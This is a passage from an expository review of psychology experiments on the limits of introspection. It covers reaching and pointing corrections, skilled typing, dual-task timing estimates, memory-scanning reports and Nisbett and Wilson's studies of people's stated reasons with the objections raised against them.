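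Awareness, as measured by the clarity ratings, thus appeared at about the same exposure as the ability to find the face. Lanfranco and colleagues found no judgement that people could make at exposures too short for awareness. In *Minimum presentation time for masked facial expression discrimination*, which used masks, people could tell expressions apart at 20 milliseconds, and their awareness ratings rose at the same exposure. Awareness and performance arose together with both methods, although people needed much longer exposures with masks.

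Discover's *Subliminal perception* describes an experiment by Holger Sperdin and colleagues in which pictures shown for a quarter of a millisecond evoked a small electrical response in the brain, even though people could not consciously detect them. This is compatible with the other results, because a brain can respond to a flash without the person being able to use it.

These exposure times, like those of other brief stimuli, don't measure how long mental steps take. In another experiment by Lanfranco and colleagues, a face shown for 4.3 milliseconds produced a larger N170 than an object did. The N170 is a brain response that usually comes about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears.

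The viewers did not report the order in the table either. Lanfranco and colleagues worked it out by comparing success rates at different exposures across the whole group. A clarity rating measured how good a viewer's overall impression was, but it did not show which features she was aware of, let alone that her brain needed more exposure to read an expression than to find a face.

Viewers in these experiments could also wait to answer until they knew what they had seen. Unhurried bets and ratings can be very accurate even if people become aware of the stimulus late, so they don't show whether people sometimes act before they are aware of what they are responding to.

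### A reach that changes course

Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) tested this in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*. They asked people to reach for an object that sometimes moved just as their hand started moving. People had to redirect their hand, and to call out "Tah!" when they became aware that the object had moved.

The hand reached peak acceleration after 120 milliseconds when the object stayed still and after 107 milliseconds when it moved, so the hand had already begun to respond to the movement by 107 milliseconds. The call came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, or 313 milliseconds after the hand's peak acceleration.

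The two tasks might have interfered with each other, for instance if correcting the reach delayed the call. To check, the researchers had people correct their reach without calling out, and call out without reaching. The timing of each response stayed the same.

Some of the 420 milliseconds is the time it takes to speak, since a person who has become aware of the movement still has to set her breath and vocal cords in motion. Other steps may also come between seeing something and reporting it. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* explains that reports rely on holding the percept in working memory and making it available to other systems. Castiello and his colleagues made their conclusion about awareness conditional on the assumption that the calls signaled it.

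Estimates of when conscious access begins give a rough idea of how the time divides between becoming aware of the movement and calling out. If people became aware of it after 140 to 220 milliseconds, as much recent work on brain signals suggests, the call came 200 to 280 milliseconds later. If awareness took 300 milliseconds, the call came 120 milliseconds later. Both delays are plausible, so the experiment doesn't show which estimate is right. On either estimate, people became aware of the movement after the hand had begun to respond.

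In a companion experiment, Castiello's *Measuring time to awareness* (1991), the object appeared to grow instead of move, and participants called out only 150 milliseconds after the first sign of a correction. The lag therefore depends on the kind of change, and neither figure is a fixed delay between an event and awareness of it.

A call may take longer to start than a hand movement, and we can assume that the difference is the same in both experiments. If people became aware of the growing object only once their hands had begun to respond, that extra time is at most 150 milliseconds. It would then account for less than half of the 313-millisecond lag when the object moved, and people would have become aware of the object's movement at least 163 milliseconds after their hands began to respond. The assumption about the growing object is the weak point, because if people noticed the growth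 before they corrected for it, speaking could account for more of the lag.

### Corrections that people were told not to make

Researchers in Lyon tested what happens when the fast correction conflicts with a person's intention. People pointed at a green dot on a touch screen, and on one trial in five the dot jumped sideways as the finger set off. The researchers told one group to follow the dot and another to stop the movement in mid-air as soon as the dot jumped.

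The people in the second group still touched the dot's new position on 9 per cent of the trials in which it jumped. Nearly all these errors occurred in movements lasting 200 to 300 milliseconds, whereas careless mistakes would have been spread over movements of every duration. In both groups, corrections began to appear at a movement time of 200 milliseconds. The instruction made no measurable difference until 240 milliseconds, so for a short period the hand followed the dot regardless of what the person had decided to do.

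This effect did not appear in a second experiment, in which a green and a red dot swapped colours so that the green target was suddenly in the other position. People told to stop made no significant number of unwanted corrections, and people told to follow the green dot managed it only when their movements took longer. The fast system seems to respond to a jump but not to a change that the brain has to work out from colour.

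A 29-year-old woman with damage to the posterior parietal cortex on both sides of the brain saw the dot jump and could say which way it had gone. She could also stop her hand in time, but unlike the healthy participants, she made very few fast corrections and none against instructions. Reporting a jump and quickly correcting for it therefore depend at least partly on different brain systems.

Healthy participants said that redirecting the hand took less concentration than stopping it. The patient found stopping easier, because to redirect her hand she first had to work out which way the dot had gone. Both descriptions fit what the measurements suggest about how each did the task. But people could have inferred the difference from how well they had done, and the researchers did not check this by asking outside observers to make the same judgements. At most, the comments suggest that people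 can sense whether a correction is effortless or deliberate, not that they can observe the steps of a fast one.

### Late awareness and missing awareness

The reaching and pointing experiments show that people can act on information before they can report it, and even against their intentions. They do not show that awareness was impossible. Castiello's participants did call out, though a few hundred milliseconds late. The people in Lyon who touched the dot when they should have stopped knew immediately that they had made a mistake, and were very frustrated.

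Participants' knowledge was mostly about things outside them. Someone who calls out "Tah!" is reporting that an object moved, and someone who is annoyed at touching the dot can feel and see where her finger has landed. Participants were not asked in either experiment whether they had noticed their own correction, when it began or what it responded to. A person could notice late that the object had moved and still have a usable memory of her hand changing course.

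In other experiments, people's hands can correct for a target's jump that they do not perceive at all, for example when it happens during a rapid eye movement. They therefore cannot report what the correction was responding to. These experiments leave open whether people could notice the change in their own movement if they attended to it.

### Two loops in skilled typing

Typing is a better test of whether people can observe their own fast actions, because it involves a long series of them and every keystroke leaves a record. A typist working at 100 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, strikes a key every 120 milliseconds. If she took as long to report a keystroke as Castiello's participants took to report a moving object, she would have typed three or four more letters by the time she spoke.

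To explain how people control such fast actions, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump propose two loops, each issuing commands and checking the results. The outer loop reads or composes the text and passes it on one word at a time. The inner loop breaks the word into letters and produces the keystroke for each. At 100 words a minute, the outer loop has about 600 milliseconds per word, and the inner loop has about 120 milliseconds per letter.

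For feedback, the outer loop checks whether the right words have appeared on the screen, while the inner loop relies on the feel of the fingers and keys. According to the theory, what typists can say about their work comes from the outer loop, which does not receive information about individual keystrokes. Typists should therefore have trouble reporting what their fingers have done.

The theory is hard to test on an ordinary computer because the screen shows whatever the fingers typed. So in 2010 Logan and Crump used software that secretly corrected some of the typists' real errors and inserted false errors into some words they had typed correctly. The researchers asked the typists whether they had typed each word correctly, and also measured their speed, since typists normally slow down briefly after a mistake.

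| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | What typists tended to report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No error | Normal |
| Error | Error | Error | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | No error | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | Error | Normal |

Typists' reports matched what appeared on the screen. They took credit for the computer's corrections and blamed themselves for errors it had inserted. But they slowed down only after their own errors, including those the computer had corrected, so their nervous systems had registered mistakes that their reports left out.

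The experiment almost has an outside-observer control. Someone watching the screen over the typist's shoulder would have given much the same answers as the typist. A bystander who could measure the pauses between keystrokes would have done better on the altered words.

But the typists might have had some access to the inner loop's error signal and dismissed it. Screens are usually reliable, so a typist who faintly senses a mistake may reasonably ignore that feeling when she sees a correct word. Logan and Crump told some typists that the computer might insert or correct errors, which gave them a reason to doubt the screen. These typists still often took credit for the computer's corrections, which makes it less likely that they were ignoring a strong signal. They may still have had a weak one, and the researchers did not train anyone to attend to the feel of a mistake or to the pause that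 follows it.

### Attending to the hands

A 2009 experiment by Logan and Crump suggests that typists would type worse if they watched their hands more closely to report keystrokes they ordinarily cannot. Skilled typists were cued before each word to type either all of it or only the letters that belong to one hand. They were markedly slower and less accurate when they had to think about one hand.

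The disruption disappeared when the researchers marked the same letters by colour, so that typists could select them without thinking about their hands. Leaving letters out therefore could not by itself explain the difficulty. Attending to one hand was also disruptive for words with no letters to leave out. Logan and Crump conclude that the outer loop has to monitor the inner loop's output to identify which hand is about to type, and that it slows the inner loop down to do so.

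This gives Comte's worry about observing one's own thinking some experimental support, at least for one skill. But the typists were trying to control their keystrokes rather than observe themselves, and having to be ready to hold some back may explain part of the slowing. Someone who tried only to notice which hand was moving might disturb her typing less.

### Where the keys are

Typists also know surprisingly little about the keyboard they use. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes research by Kristy Snyder, Logan and colleagues in which skilled typists put only 57 per cent of the letters in the right place on a blank paper keyboard. They got 79 per cent right when a cue directed them to a specific key, and 94 per cent when they typed. Other research has found that typists are poor at judging the distances and angles between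 keys.

These tests measure lasting knowledge, so they do not test introspection directly, but they bear on how much a typist could say about how she types. If she cannot say where a letter is, she cannot fully explain how her finger gets there, even if she notices every movement. She does far better than chance, since placing the letters at random would put only about one of them in the right position. But she cannot state a good part of the knowledge she can use when typing.

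One explanation is that typists once knew the key positions and lost that knowledge as typing became automatic. Ericsson and Simon's theory would lead us to expect this, because it holds that practice removes intermediate steps from short-term memory. But the research that Vanderbilt University describes suggests that novices don't explicitly learn the key positions in the first place. The two ideas may be compatible, because a beginner who looks for each letter can see where it is and press the key without memorizing its position.

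## Experiments in which people estimate the timing and steps of their own processing

A person who tries to report her mental steps as they happen will fall behind. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking her after a task how long it took or how many steps it involved. They can then compare her answer with the measured time or with the number of steps that a theory predicts.

Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, introduced a method they call quantified introspection. After each trial of a standard laboratory task, people estimated their response time by marking a point on a line. The researchers analysed these estimates as they did the measured times. If people take 50 milliseconds longer over a harder version of a task, for example, their estimates should go up too. Someone who underestimates all her response times can still do well on this test if her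 estimates rise and fall with the real times.

When people only had to compare two numbers, their estimates of their response times closely followed the real times. If they had to judge a tone first and the numbers came soon after it, they took much longer to respond to the numbers, but their estimates did not change. In the lecture *Introspection et métacognition*, Dehaene (2011) calls this unreported slowing massive.

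### The delay that people leave out

Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period effect. They usually explain it by dividing each task into three stages. In the perceptual stage the brain identifies the stimulus, in the central stage it chooses a response, and in the motor stage it carries the response out. The brain can identify one stimulus while it is choosing a response to another, but it can choose only one response at a time. If an image appears while someone is still deciding about a sound, the decision about the image has to wait. The time she takes to respond to the image is then:

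RT2 = P2 + C2 + M2 + max(0, P1 + C1 − SOA − P2)

P, C and M are the durations of the perceptual, central and motor stages, with 1 for the sound and 2 for the image. SOA (stimulus onset asynchrony) is the time between the start of the sound and the appearance of the image. The last term is the wait. Measured from the start of the sound, the decision about the sound ends at P1 + C1, and the brain has identified the image at SOA + P2. If the brain identifies the image before the decision about the sound ends, the wait is the difference between these two times. Otherwise it is zero.

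Suppose P1 and P2 are both 100 milliseconds, C1 is 250, C2 is 200 and M2 is 100. These values are invented, and delays in real experiments are often longer. The table gives the time of each event in milliseconds from the start of the sound.

| Event | Gap of 50 ms | Gap of 1,250 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Image appears | 50 | 1,250 |
| Brain has identified the image | 150 | 1,350 |
| Decision about the sound ends | 350 | 350 |
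| Decision about the image begins | 350 | 1,350 |
| Person responds to the image | 650 | 1,650 |
| **Response time for the image (RT2)** | **600** | **400** |

With the short gap, processing of the image pauses for 200 milliseconds, from the 150-millisecond mark to the 350-millisecond mark, so the response takes 600 milliseconds instead of 400. People leave this pause out of their estimates.

The formula also makes a prediction that researchers can use to check that the wait is real. If the image is harder to see and P2 rises by 50 milliseconds, the response after a long gap should take 50 milliseconds longer. After a short gap, the extra perceptual work fits into the wait and should add nothing to the response time. Bryce and Bratzke (2014), in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, found roughly this pattern. Covering a plus or minus sign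 with random squares to make it harder to see slowed people down less when the gap was short.

### Late awareness or a feeling of difficulty

Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Mapping introspection's blind spot* that people leave out the wait because they become aware of the image late. While someone is deciding about the sound, the image has reached her visual system but remains what global workspace theory calls preconscious. It seems to her that the second task starts only once she has dealt with the first.

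The researchers first trained people to estimate the length of sounds between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. People's estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the real durations. After each trial in the main experiment, people answered four questions. They estimated how long they had taken over the sound and over the image, and how far apart the two had started. They also said whether the image had appeared before or after their decision about the sound, and by how much. They were accurate about the sound task, and when the image came after their decision, they estimated the interval fairly well. When it came during the decision, they were largely unaware of the delay in processing it. When the sound and image began together, they overestimated the gap between them by about 250 milliseconds.

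Bryce and Bratzke were unconvinced, because Corallo and colleagues had found a similar overestimate when people only judged the gap, without responding to either stimulus. The overestimate may therefore reflect a general tendency to judge short durations as closer to the average than they are.

They also used late awareness to derive a prediction that the results did not support. In the example above, someone who becomes aware of the image at 350 milliseconds and responds at 650 should estimate her response time as 300. After a long gap, when nothing delays her awareness, she should estimate the full 400. Her estimates should therefore rise as the gap gets longer, but those of Corallo's and Marti's participants did not. The prediction assumes that people normally include the perceptual stage in their estimates. Another of Corallo's experiments suggests that they do, because people gave longer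 estimates when the image was hard to see, though only after a long gap.

Bryce and Bratzke suggested that people judge how long a task took partly by how difficult it felt. A decision that has to wait is no harder than one that can start at once, so someone who relies on difficulty will leave the wait out of their estimate. To test this, they collected ratings of difficulty as well as estimates of time. When the sound came first, 16 people took 366 milliseconds longer over the second task at the shortest gap than at the longest, but their estimates did not reflect the delay. For another 16 people, who did the tasks with the image first, the delay was 602 milliseconds, and their estimates included a small part of it. They also rated the second task as harder at short gaps and made more errors in it, so they might have inferred the extra time from the extra difficulty.

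### The order of sound and image

Seven years later, the same researchers came to think that the order of the stimuli mattered more than they had realised. In *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot*, Bryce and Bratzke (2021) described six experiments that asked people for more detailed reports. After each trial, people placed markers on a timeline to show when the sound, the image and their two button presses occurred, and the researchers calculated the estimated response times from the markers. In one experiment, people marked only the image and their response to it. People again failed to report the delay in the three experiments where the sound came first, but in the three where the image came first, they reported that short gaps slowed their second response more than their first.

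This is a problem for Marti's explanation, because a general bottleneck in awareness should not depend on whether the sound or the image comes first. One of the sound-first experiments tested the explanation more directly by making the decision about the sound harder. If people become aware of the image only after that decision, they should have placed the image's marker later, but they did not. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a small shift.

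Bryce and Bratzke now attribute the blind spot to memory. The response buttons clicked audibly, so in the image-first experiments people saw an image and then heard three sounds, the tone and the two clicks. People may remember these sounds as a rhythm, which is easier to hold in memory than a mixture of sounds and images. When the tone came first, the image interrupted the rhythm. In that condition, people placed the markers more accurately when there was more time between the two middle events of the trial, perhaps because they could use the time to rehearse what had happened so far. The extra time made little or no difference when the image came first.

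The memory explanation fits the results, but Bryce and Bratzke arrived at it after seeing them. If it is right, people should do worse when headphones block out the clicks and better when both stimuli are sounds, but this still needs testing. The sound-first and image-first experiments also had different participants. Memory for rhythm cannot explain everything, because people reconstructed about half of the sound-first trials accurately or mostly accurately.

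An earlier experiment by Bryce and Bratzke comes close to an outside-observer control. They replayed recorded trials to people who only had to watch and listen before placing the markers. These observers reproduced the delay well even when the sound came first. People who had done the tasks themselves did not, so doing the tasks evidently made the delay harder to reproduce.

The replay experiment also limits what one can conclude from the image-first results. A response time is the interval between a stimulus and a button press, and anyone in the room can observe both. A person who remembers when they happened can estimate her response time correctly without knowing anything about what her brain did in between. So people's better performance with the image first is not evidence of privileged access.

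### Total time and switching between tasks

People seem to be better at judging the total length of a trial than the second response time alone. In *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, Bratzke and Bryce (2022) asked 16 people to estimate the time from the start of the sound to their last response. On average, these estimates correlated with the real totals at 0.70, compared with 0.24 for estimates of the second response time.

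This is less impressive than it sounds. In the worked example, the total is 650 milliseconds with the short gap and 1,650 with the long one. Nearly anyone could distinguish these totals by noticing the gap between the sound and the image, without being aware of the wait. But people also gave slightly longer totals when the image was hard to see, which the gap cannot explain.

The same experiment gives unusually clear evidence that people sometimes infer their response times. Half of the participants estimated total times before response times. They reported taking 222 milliseconds longer to respond to the image at the longest gap than at the shortest, although people actually responded faster at the longest gap. They had probably learned that trials with a long gap take longer overall and wrongly applied this to their response times. The participants who estimated response times first did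 not make this mistake. However, each group had only eight people.

People estimate their own timing much better when one task ends before the next begins. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Timing of internal processes*, gave 20 students two quick tasks in a row, separated by a fifth of a second. In each task, the students judged either whether a digit was odd or even, or whether a letter belonged to a list they had just memorised. When the second task differed in kind from the first, they took 76 milliseconds longer to do it, and their estimates of how long they took rose by 45 milliseconds.

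The length of a delay therefore does not determine whether people report it. They left out a wait of more than 300 milliseconds when two tasks overlapped, but reported more than half of a 76-millisecond delay when the tasks came one after the other. These are averages over many trials, so they don't show that anyone could notice a 76-millisecond difference in a single trial.

### Searching a memorised list

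A switching delay of 76 milliseconds may contain several steps. To find out whether people can observe steps lasting tens of milliseconds, researchers need a task that repeats the same short step a known number of times. The best-known candidate is a memory task that Saul Sternberg described in 1966. A person memorises a short list of digits and then says whether a test digit was on it. Each digit on the list adds about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn, taking about 38 milliseconds per comparison.

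More surprisingly, Sternberg also concluded that the search always runs to the end of the list, even after finding a match. If it stopped at a match, a six-digit list would require six comparisons to establish that the test digit is missing, but only three and a half on average to find one that is there. Each extra digit would then add half as much time when the test digit is on the list as when it is not. Sternberg found that it added the same amount in both cases. Many researchers now prefer a different explanation, in which people have access to all the items at once and the response times only look like those of a one-by-one search. Sternberg was still defending his account in 2016.

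The task-switching experiment shows that people's time estimates increase with the size of the list. When the students had memorised six letters rather than two, they took 81 milliseconds longer over the second task, and their estimates rose by 40 milliseconds. In half of the trials the second task was about a digit and required no search, so dividing 81 by the four extra letters does not give the search time per letter. If the whole slowdown came from the other half, it would be about 40 milliseconds per letter, close to Sternberg's figure, but a longer list might also have slowed the judgements about digits.

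Bratzke and Bryce looked at individual trials to check whether the students gave longer estimates for six letters simply because they assumed that a longer list takes longer to search. The real response time predicted the estimate, and list size added nothing significant to the prediction, though it had some influence when they analysed only the trials with a search. The students therefore seem to have judged mainly how long they took. But a person can notice that a response took longer without knowing whether the extra time went on four short steps or one long one.

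### How many letters did you search?

Reyes and Sackur (2018), in *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, asked people about the steps themselves. In their first experiment, 18 people saw six consonants one at a time, then two of those letters side by side, and decided which of the two had come later in the list. They then marked on a scale from "no item" to "all items" how many letters they had scanned before deciding. Earlier research suggests that people do this task by working back through the list one letter at a time until they reach one of the two. Participants' reports fitted this account, as they said they had scanned fewer letters when the correct letter was nearer the end of the list.

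In another experiment, 22 people decided which of two letters had been on the list at all, which is close to Sternberg's task. They reported scanning more letters when the list was longer. In lists of four and six, the letter's position didn't affect their reports, except that they reported scanning fewer letters when it was last. In lists of eight, they also reported somewhat fewer for other letters near the end. Thirteen people then did both tasks in random order with lists of six. When they judged order, their reports again depended on the letter's position, but when they judged presence, only the last letter made a difference.

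If people had produced these numbers by going through the list again when they saw the scale, they should have taken longer to answer when the correct letter was near the beginning, but in the first experiment they did not. They might have relied on how long their decision took, but response time could statistically account for only 68 per cent of the effect of position in that experiment.

The experiment with mixed tasks gives better evidence that people were not just judging their own speed. When they decided whether a letter had been on the list, they were faster and more accurate for letters nearer the end, even excluding the last letter. But they reported scanning about the same number of letters for every position before the last. If they had relied on speed alone, their reports should also have changed with position.

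But the reports do not show how the search works. In Sternberg's account, people always go through the whole list, so the number of letters they scan should depend on the list's length and not on the letter's position in it. Reyes and Sackur expected the same pattern because they think people have access to all the letters at once. Someone who could observe the comparisons should be able to say which account is right, but the scale gave participants no way to say this, so the experiment does not show whether they could.

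There is better evidence that people can count slower steps. Dehaene describes a 1972 experiment by Neal Kroll and Michael Kellicut, in which people tried to remember three letters while doing something else, then reported how often they had silently repeated them. Their counts predicted recall better than objective measures of rehearsal did. Silently repeating three letters probably takes most of a second, many times longer than one of Sternberg's comparisons. It also puts words into short-term memory, where people can access them for a report, according to Ericsson and Simon's theory.

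### Access to the steps or inference from difficulty

Reyes and Sackur acknowledge that their participants may have been reporting how confident they felt or how hard the decision seemed. In the task about order, people made errors in 5 per cent of trials when the correct letter was the last in the list and in 30 per cent when it was the second. A participant who felt unsure could have inferred that she had searched a long way. She also knew which task she was doing, and after answering she had some idea of where the letter had been. An outside observer with the same information might have guessed that deciding which of two letters came later means going back through the list, but the researchers did not ask outside observers to try.

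It is hard to tell whether people have access to their own processing or infer it from a feeling, because the feeling is usually a good guide. In an experiment by Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter, which Dehaene also describes, people had to decide quickly whether they could recall the answer to an arithmetic problem. They chose recall more often for problems they had practised more. But when the researchers turned a practised multiplication into an addition, people tried to recall the answer in 58 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for entirely new multiplications. They had never learned the answer to the addition, so they must have been judging by how familiar the problem looked.

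Reyes and Sackur first asked people to count their own mental steps in *Introspection during visual search* (2014). Some searches are effortless, such as finding a red dot among green ones, while others take effort, such as finding a red vertical line among red horizontal and green vertical ones. People estimated how many objects they had scanned, and the researchers took account of their response times and eye movements. They concluded that people combine what they notice about their own behaviour with some monitoring of the search itself. In *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search* (2015), Marti, Bayet and Dehaene studied people's ability to report where their own eyes had stopped. The eyes usually rest for a fifth of a second or more at each stop, so these steps too are slower than Sternberg's comparisons.

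A person could answer such questions from a theory of how visual search works, since most people know that a red dot among green ones is easy to find. *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate* reports that people have detailed theories of this kind, which differ from person to person. Even someone who answered more accurately than an outside observer might therefore be relying on a theory rather than introspection.

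In *Introspective access to implicit shifts of attention*, Reyes and Sackur (2017) tried to stop people from relying on theories about which displays are hard by changing the search without people's knowledge. Just before the display, they flashed a barely visible cue meant to guide attention. People's reports of how complex the search had been still depended partly on this guidance. Since people were not supposed to notice the cue, they could not easily have allowed for it in their theories. This is the best evidence from these experiments that people have some access to influences on a fast process. But a well-guided search may also feel easier, and a person who reports a simple search may be reporting only that feeling.

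For memory search, Reyes and Sackur suggest using brain recordings to test whether people's reports reflect the search itself or only a general feeling of confidence. Some rhythms in frontal lobe activity accompany storing and retrieving items in short-term memory, and researchers might be able to derive from them a measure of the search that does not depend on what people say. If the number of letters people reported tracked this measure more closely than their confidence did, while their confidence better predicted whether their answers were correct, the reports would have to contain some information about the search beyond confidence.

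## Experiments that compare people's stated reasons with the measured causes

People often have to say why they chose or liked something. Experimenters can check such an answer by changing one feature of the situation for some people and not for others. If the change affects what people do, it is a cause of their behaviour, whether or not they mention it. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their argument as perhaps the most famous in the psychology of introspection.

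### Stockings, shocks and swinging cords

Nisbett and Wilson ran two of these experiments in shops, where they pretended to conduct a consumer survey and asked passers-by which of four garments was the best quality. One group of 378 people saw four different nightgowns, and another of 52 saw four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favoured the right-most item, and people chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered. The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers put off choosing until they have seen everything, which favours the items they look at last.

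Earlier, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter had given people a placebo pill before a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some participants that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are common symptoms of electric shock. The researchers expected this group to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. These participants accepted four times as much current as the others, but only 3 of the 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical participant suggested that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks. When the researchers explained their hypothesis, people tended to say that it was probably true of others but not of themselves.

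The third example is a puzzle that Norman Maier devised in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Many said the idea had just dawned on them. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before he gave them the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. This makes it doubtful that even the people who named the right hint had observed its effect on their thinking.

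One participant, a psychology professor, reported that an image of monkeys swinging from trees had come to mind along with the solution. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the image occurred and may have helped, but they class it as an intermediate result rather than the process that solved the problem.

### The outside observers

These mistakes show that people can be wrong about causes, but they don't show how people arrive at their explanations. Predictions from people who had not taken part gave better evidence of that. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, participants were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but they insisted that the others had made no difference. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to new people, those people also predicted no difference.

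Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words and then answer unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students usually gave other reasons, such as that their mothers used Tide. Observers who only heard about the experiment tended to agree with the students about which pairs would influence answers. Both groups' judgements correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

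Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the most thorough comparison. Their participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants judged her on four qualities and rated how much each factor had influenced each judgement. The researchers measured each factor's actual influence by comparing the average judgements of participants with and without it. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

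| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers did just as well on it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson argue that everyone learns what counts as a sign of intelligence, whereas there is no common belief that expecting to meet someone makes her seem more flexible. Each correlation covers only five factors, so the exact values are unreliable, but the close agreement between participants and observers suggests that both relied on the same general beliefs.

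Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should treat a person's report as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the answers of outside observers. The outside-observer control, which researchers now also use with language models, comes from this requirement. The underlying argument came from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who held that if people describe themselves just as observers would, we need not suppose that they draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

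### What Nisbett and Wilson concluded

Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions about judgements, choices and other "higher order" responses. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected their response, and any introspective access they have is "not sufficient to produce generally correct or reliable reports". Second, when people explain a response, they may be judging which causes seem plausible instead of remembering what happened. Third, when their explanations are right, it is because a plausible cause happened to be the real one. The third conclusion has the least direct support, since participants who only match the observers, as they did on intelligence, may still have some access.

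Nisbett and Wilson left open whether people could report accurately under other conditions. They wrote that ruling this out would require researchers to interrupt mental processes as they happened, tell people in advance to attend to their thinking, or coach them in introspection. They also accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, emotions and plans, and of what they are attending to. Such knowledge can help someone explain her own behaviour better than an observer could, even if she has no access to the process behind it. For example, someone who knows that she generally hates strangers slapping her on the back can explain her irritation better than a bystander can.

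Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions about what would influence people were generally no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Objections to the evidence

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the argument could not be falsified. If inaccurate reports show a lack of access and accurate ones are lucky guesses, no report could count against it. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the "process" that people supposedly cannot observe. The outside-observer control partly answers the first objection, because participants could have outperformed the observers, and that would have counted against the argument. The second is harder to answer, since any process can be broken down into smaller ones.

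Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics, because Nisbett and Bellows had compared group averages, which don't show whether a particular person knew what had influenced her. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found small but significant correlations. People who said a factor had influenced them tended to be those whose judgements it had actually influenced.

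A related objection is that each participant saw only one version of the situation. The researchers could detect a factor's effect only by comparing groups, so it seems unfair to expect a participant to detect it from a single case. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, suggested ironically that the method guarantees an apparent lack of self-insight. Many participants may also have been right to deny an influence. In the word experiment, the memorised pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 per cent, so about half of the students who gave one would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson tried to allow for this by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than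 were estimated to have been influenced.

Nisbett and Lee Ross later defended the design by arguing that "life itself has a between design", meaning that people normally meet only one version of a person or a choice. They added that participants who see several versions can work out what influenced them by watching their own behaviour.

MacCoun describes conflicting results from several later studies that measured causes for each individual. Peter White had people rate 32 fictitious people and found that, for three traits, reports made immediately were more accurate than reports made a week later. Wright and Rip asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges. Both groups reported the influences on their own rankings more accurately than those on their relatives' rankings, which was a demanding comparison because they knew the people they were judging. But when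 Weiss and Brown had women record their moods and possible influences on those moods every day for two months, the women's beliefs about the influences differed greatly from the measured effects and were almost identical to outside observers' guesses.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. They also argue that similar answers from observers are a poor test of access, because observers might have guessed the same expectations. This could explain why people said that a noise outside the room had spoiled a film, when it had not affected their ratings. It explains the stockings result less well, because the interviewer practically invited people to mention position.

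Nisbett and Ross wrote that nobody can observe how one mental event influences another, because causal processes can only be inferred. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, point out that if this is true by definition, no experiment is needed to show that "people can't observe the unobservable". They do not dispute that people often miss influences on their decisions, but they suggest that people may observe their thoughts and feelings when they decide, and then infer which of these caused the decision. That would give people an advantage over outside observers even if they never observe the causation itself.

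*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a similar objection to the stockings experiment. It argues that the experimenters asked about the causes of a decision, and only after it was over, so they did not test introspection of the decision process. The objection is fair, but people who ask someone why she chose something usually want to know the causes.

### Making the judgement fit the theory

Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the job-applicant experiment with 96 business students. They told half to form an overall impression of the woman and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. Both groups then made the same judgements and reported what had influenced them. The correlation between reported and actual influences was 0.25 for the impression group and 0.97 for the memorisation group.

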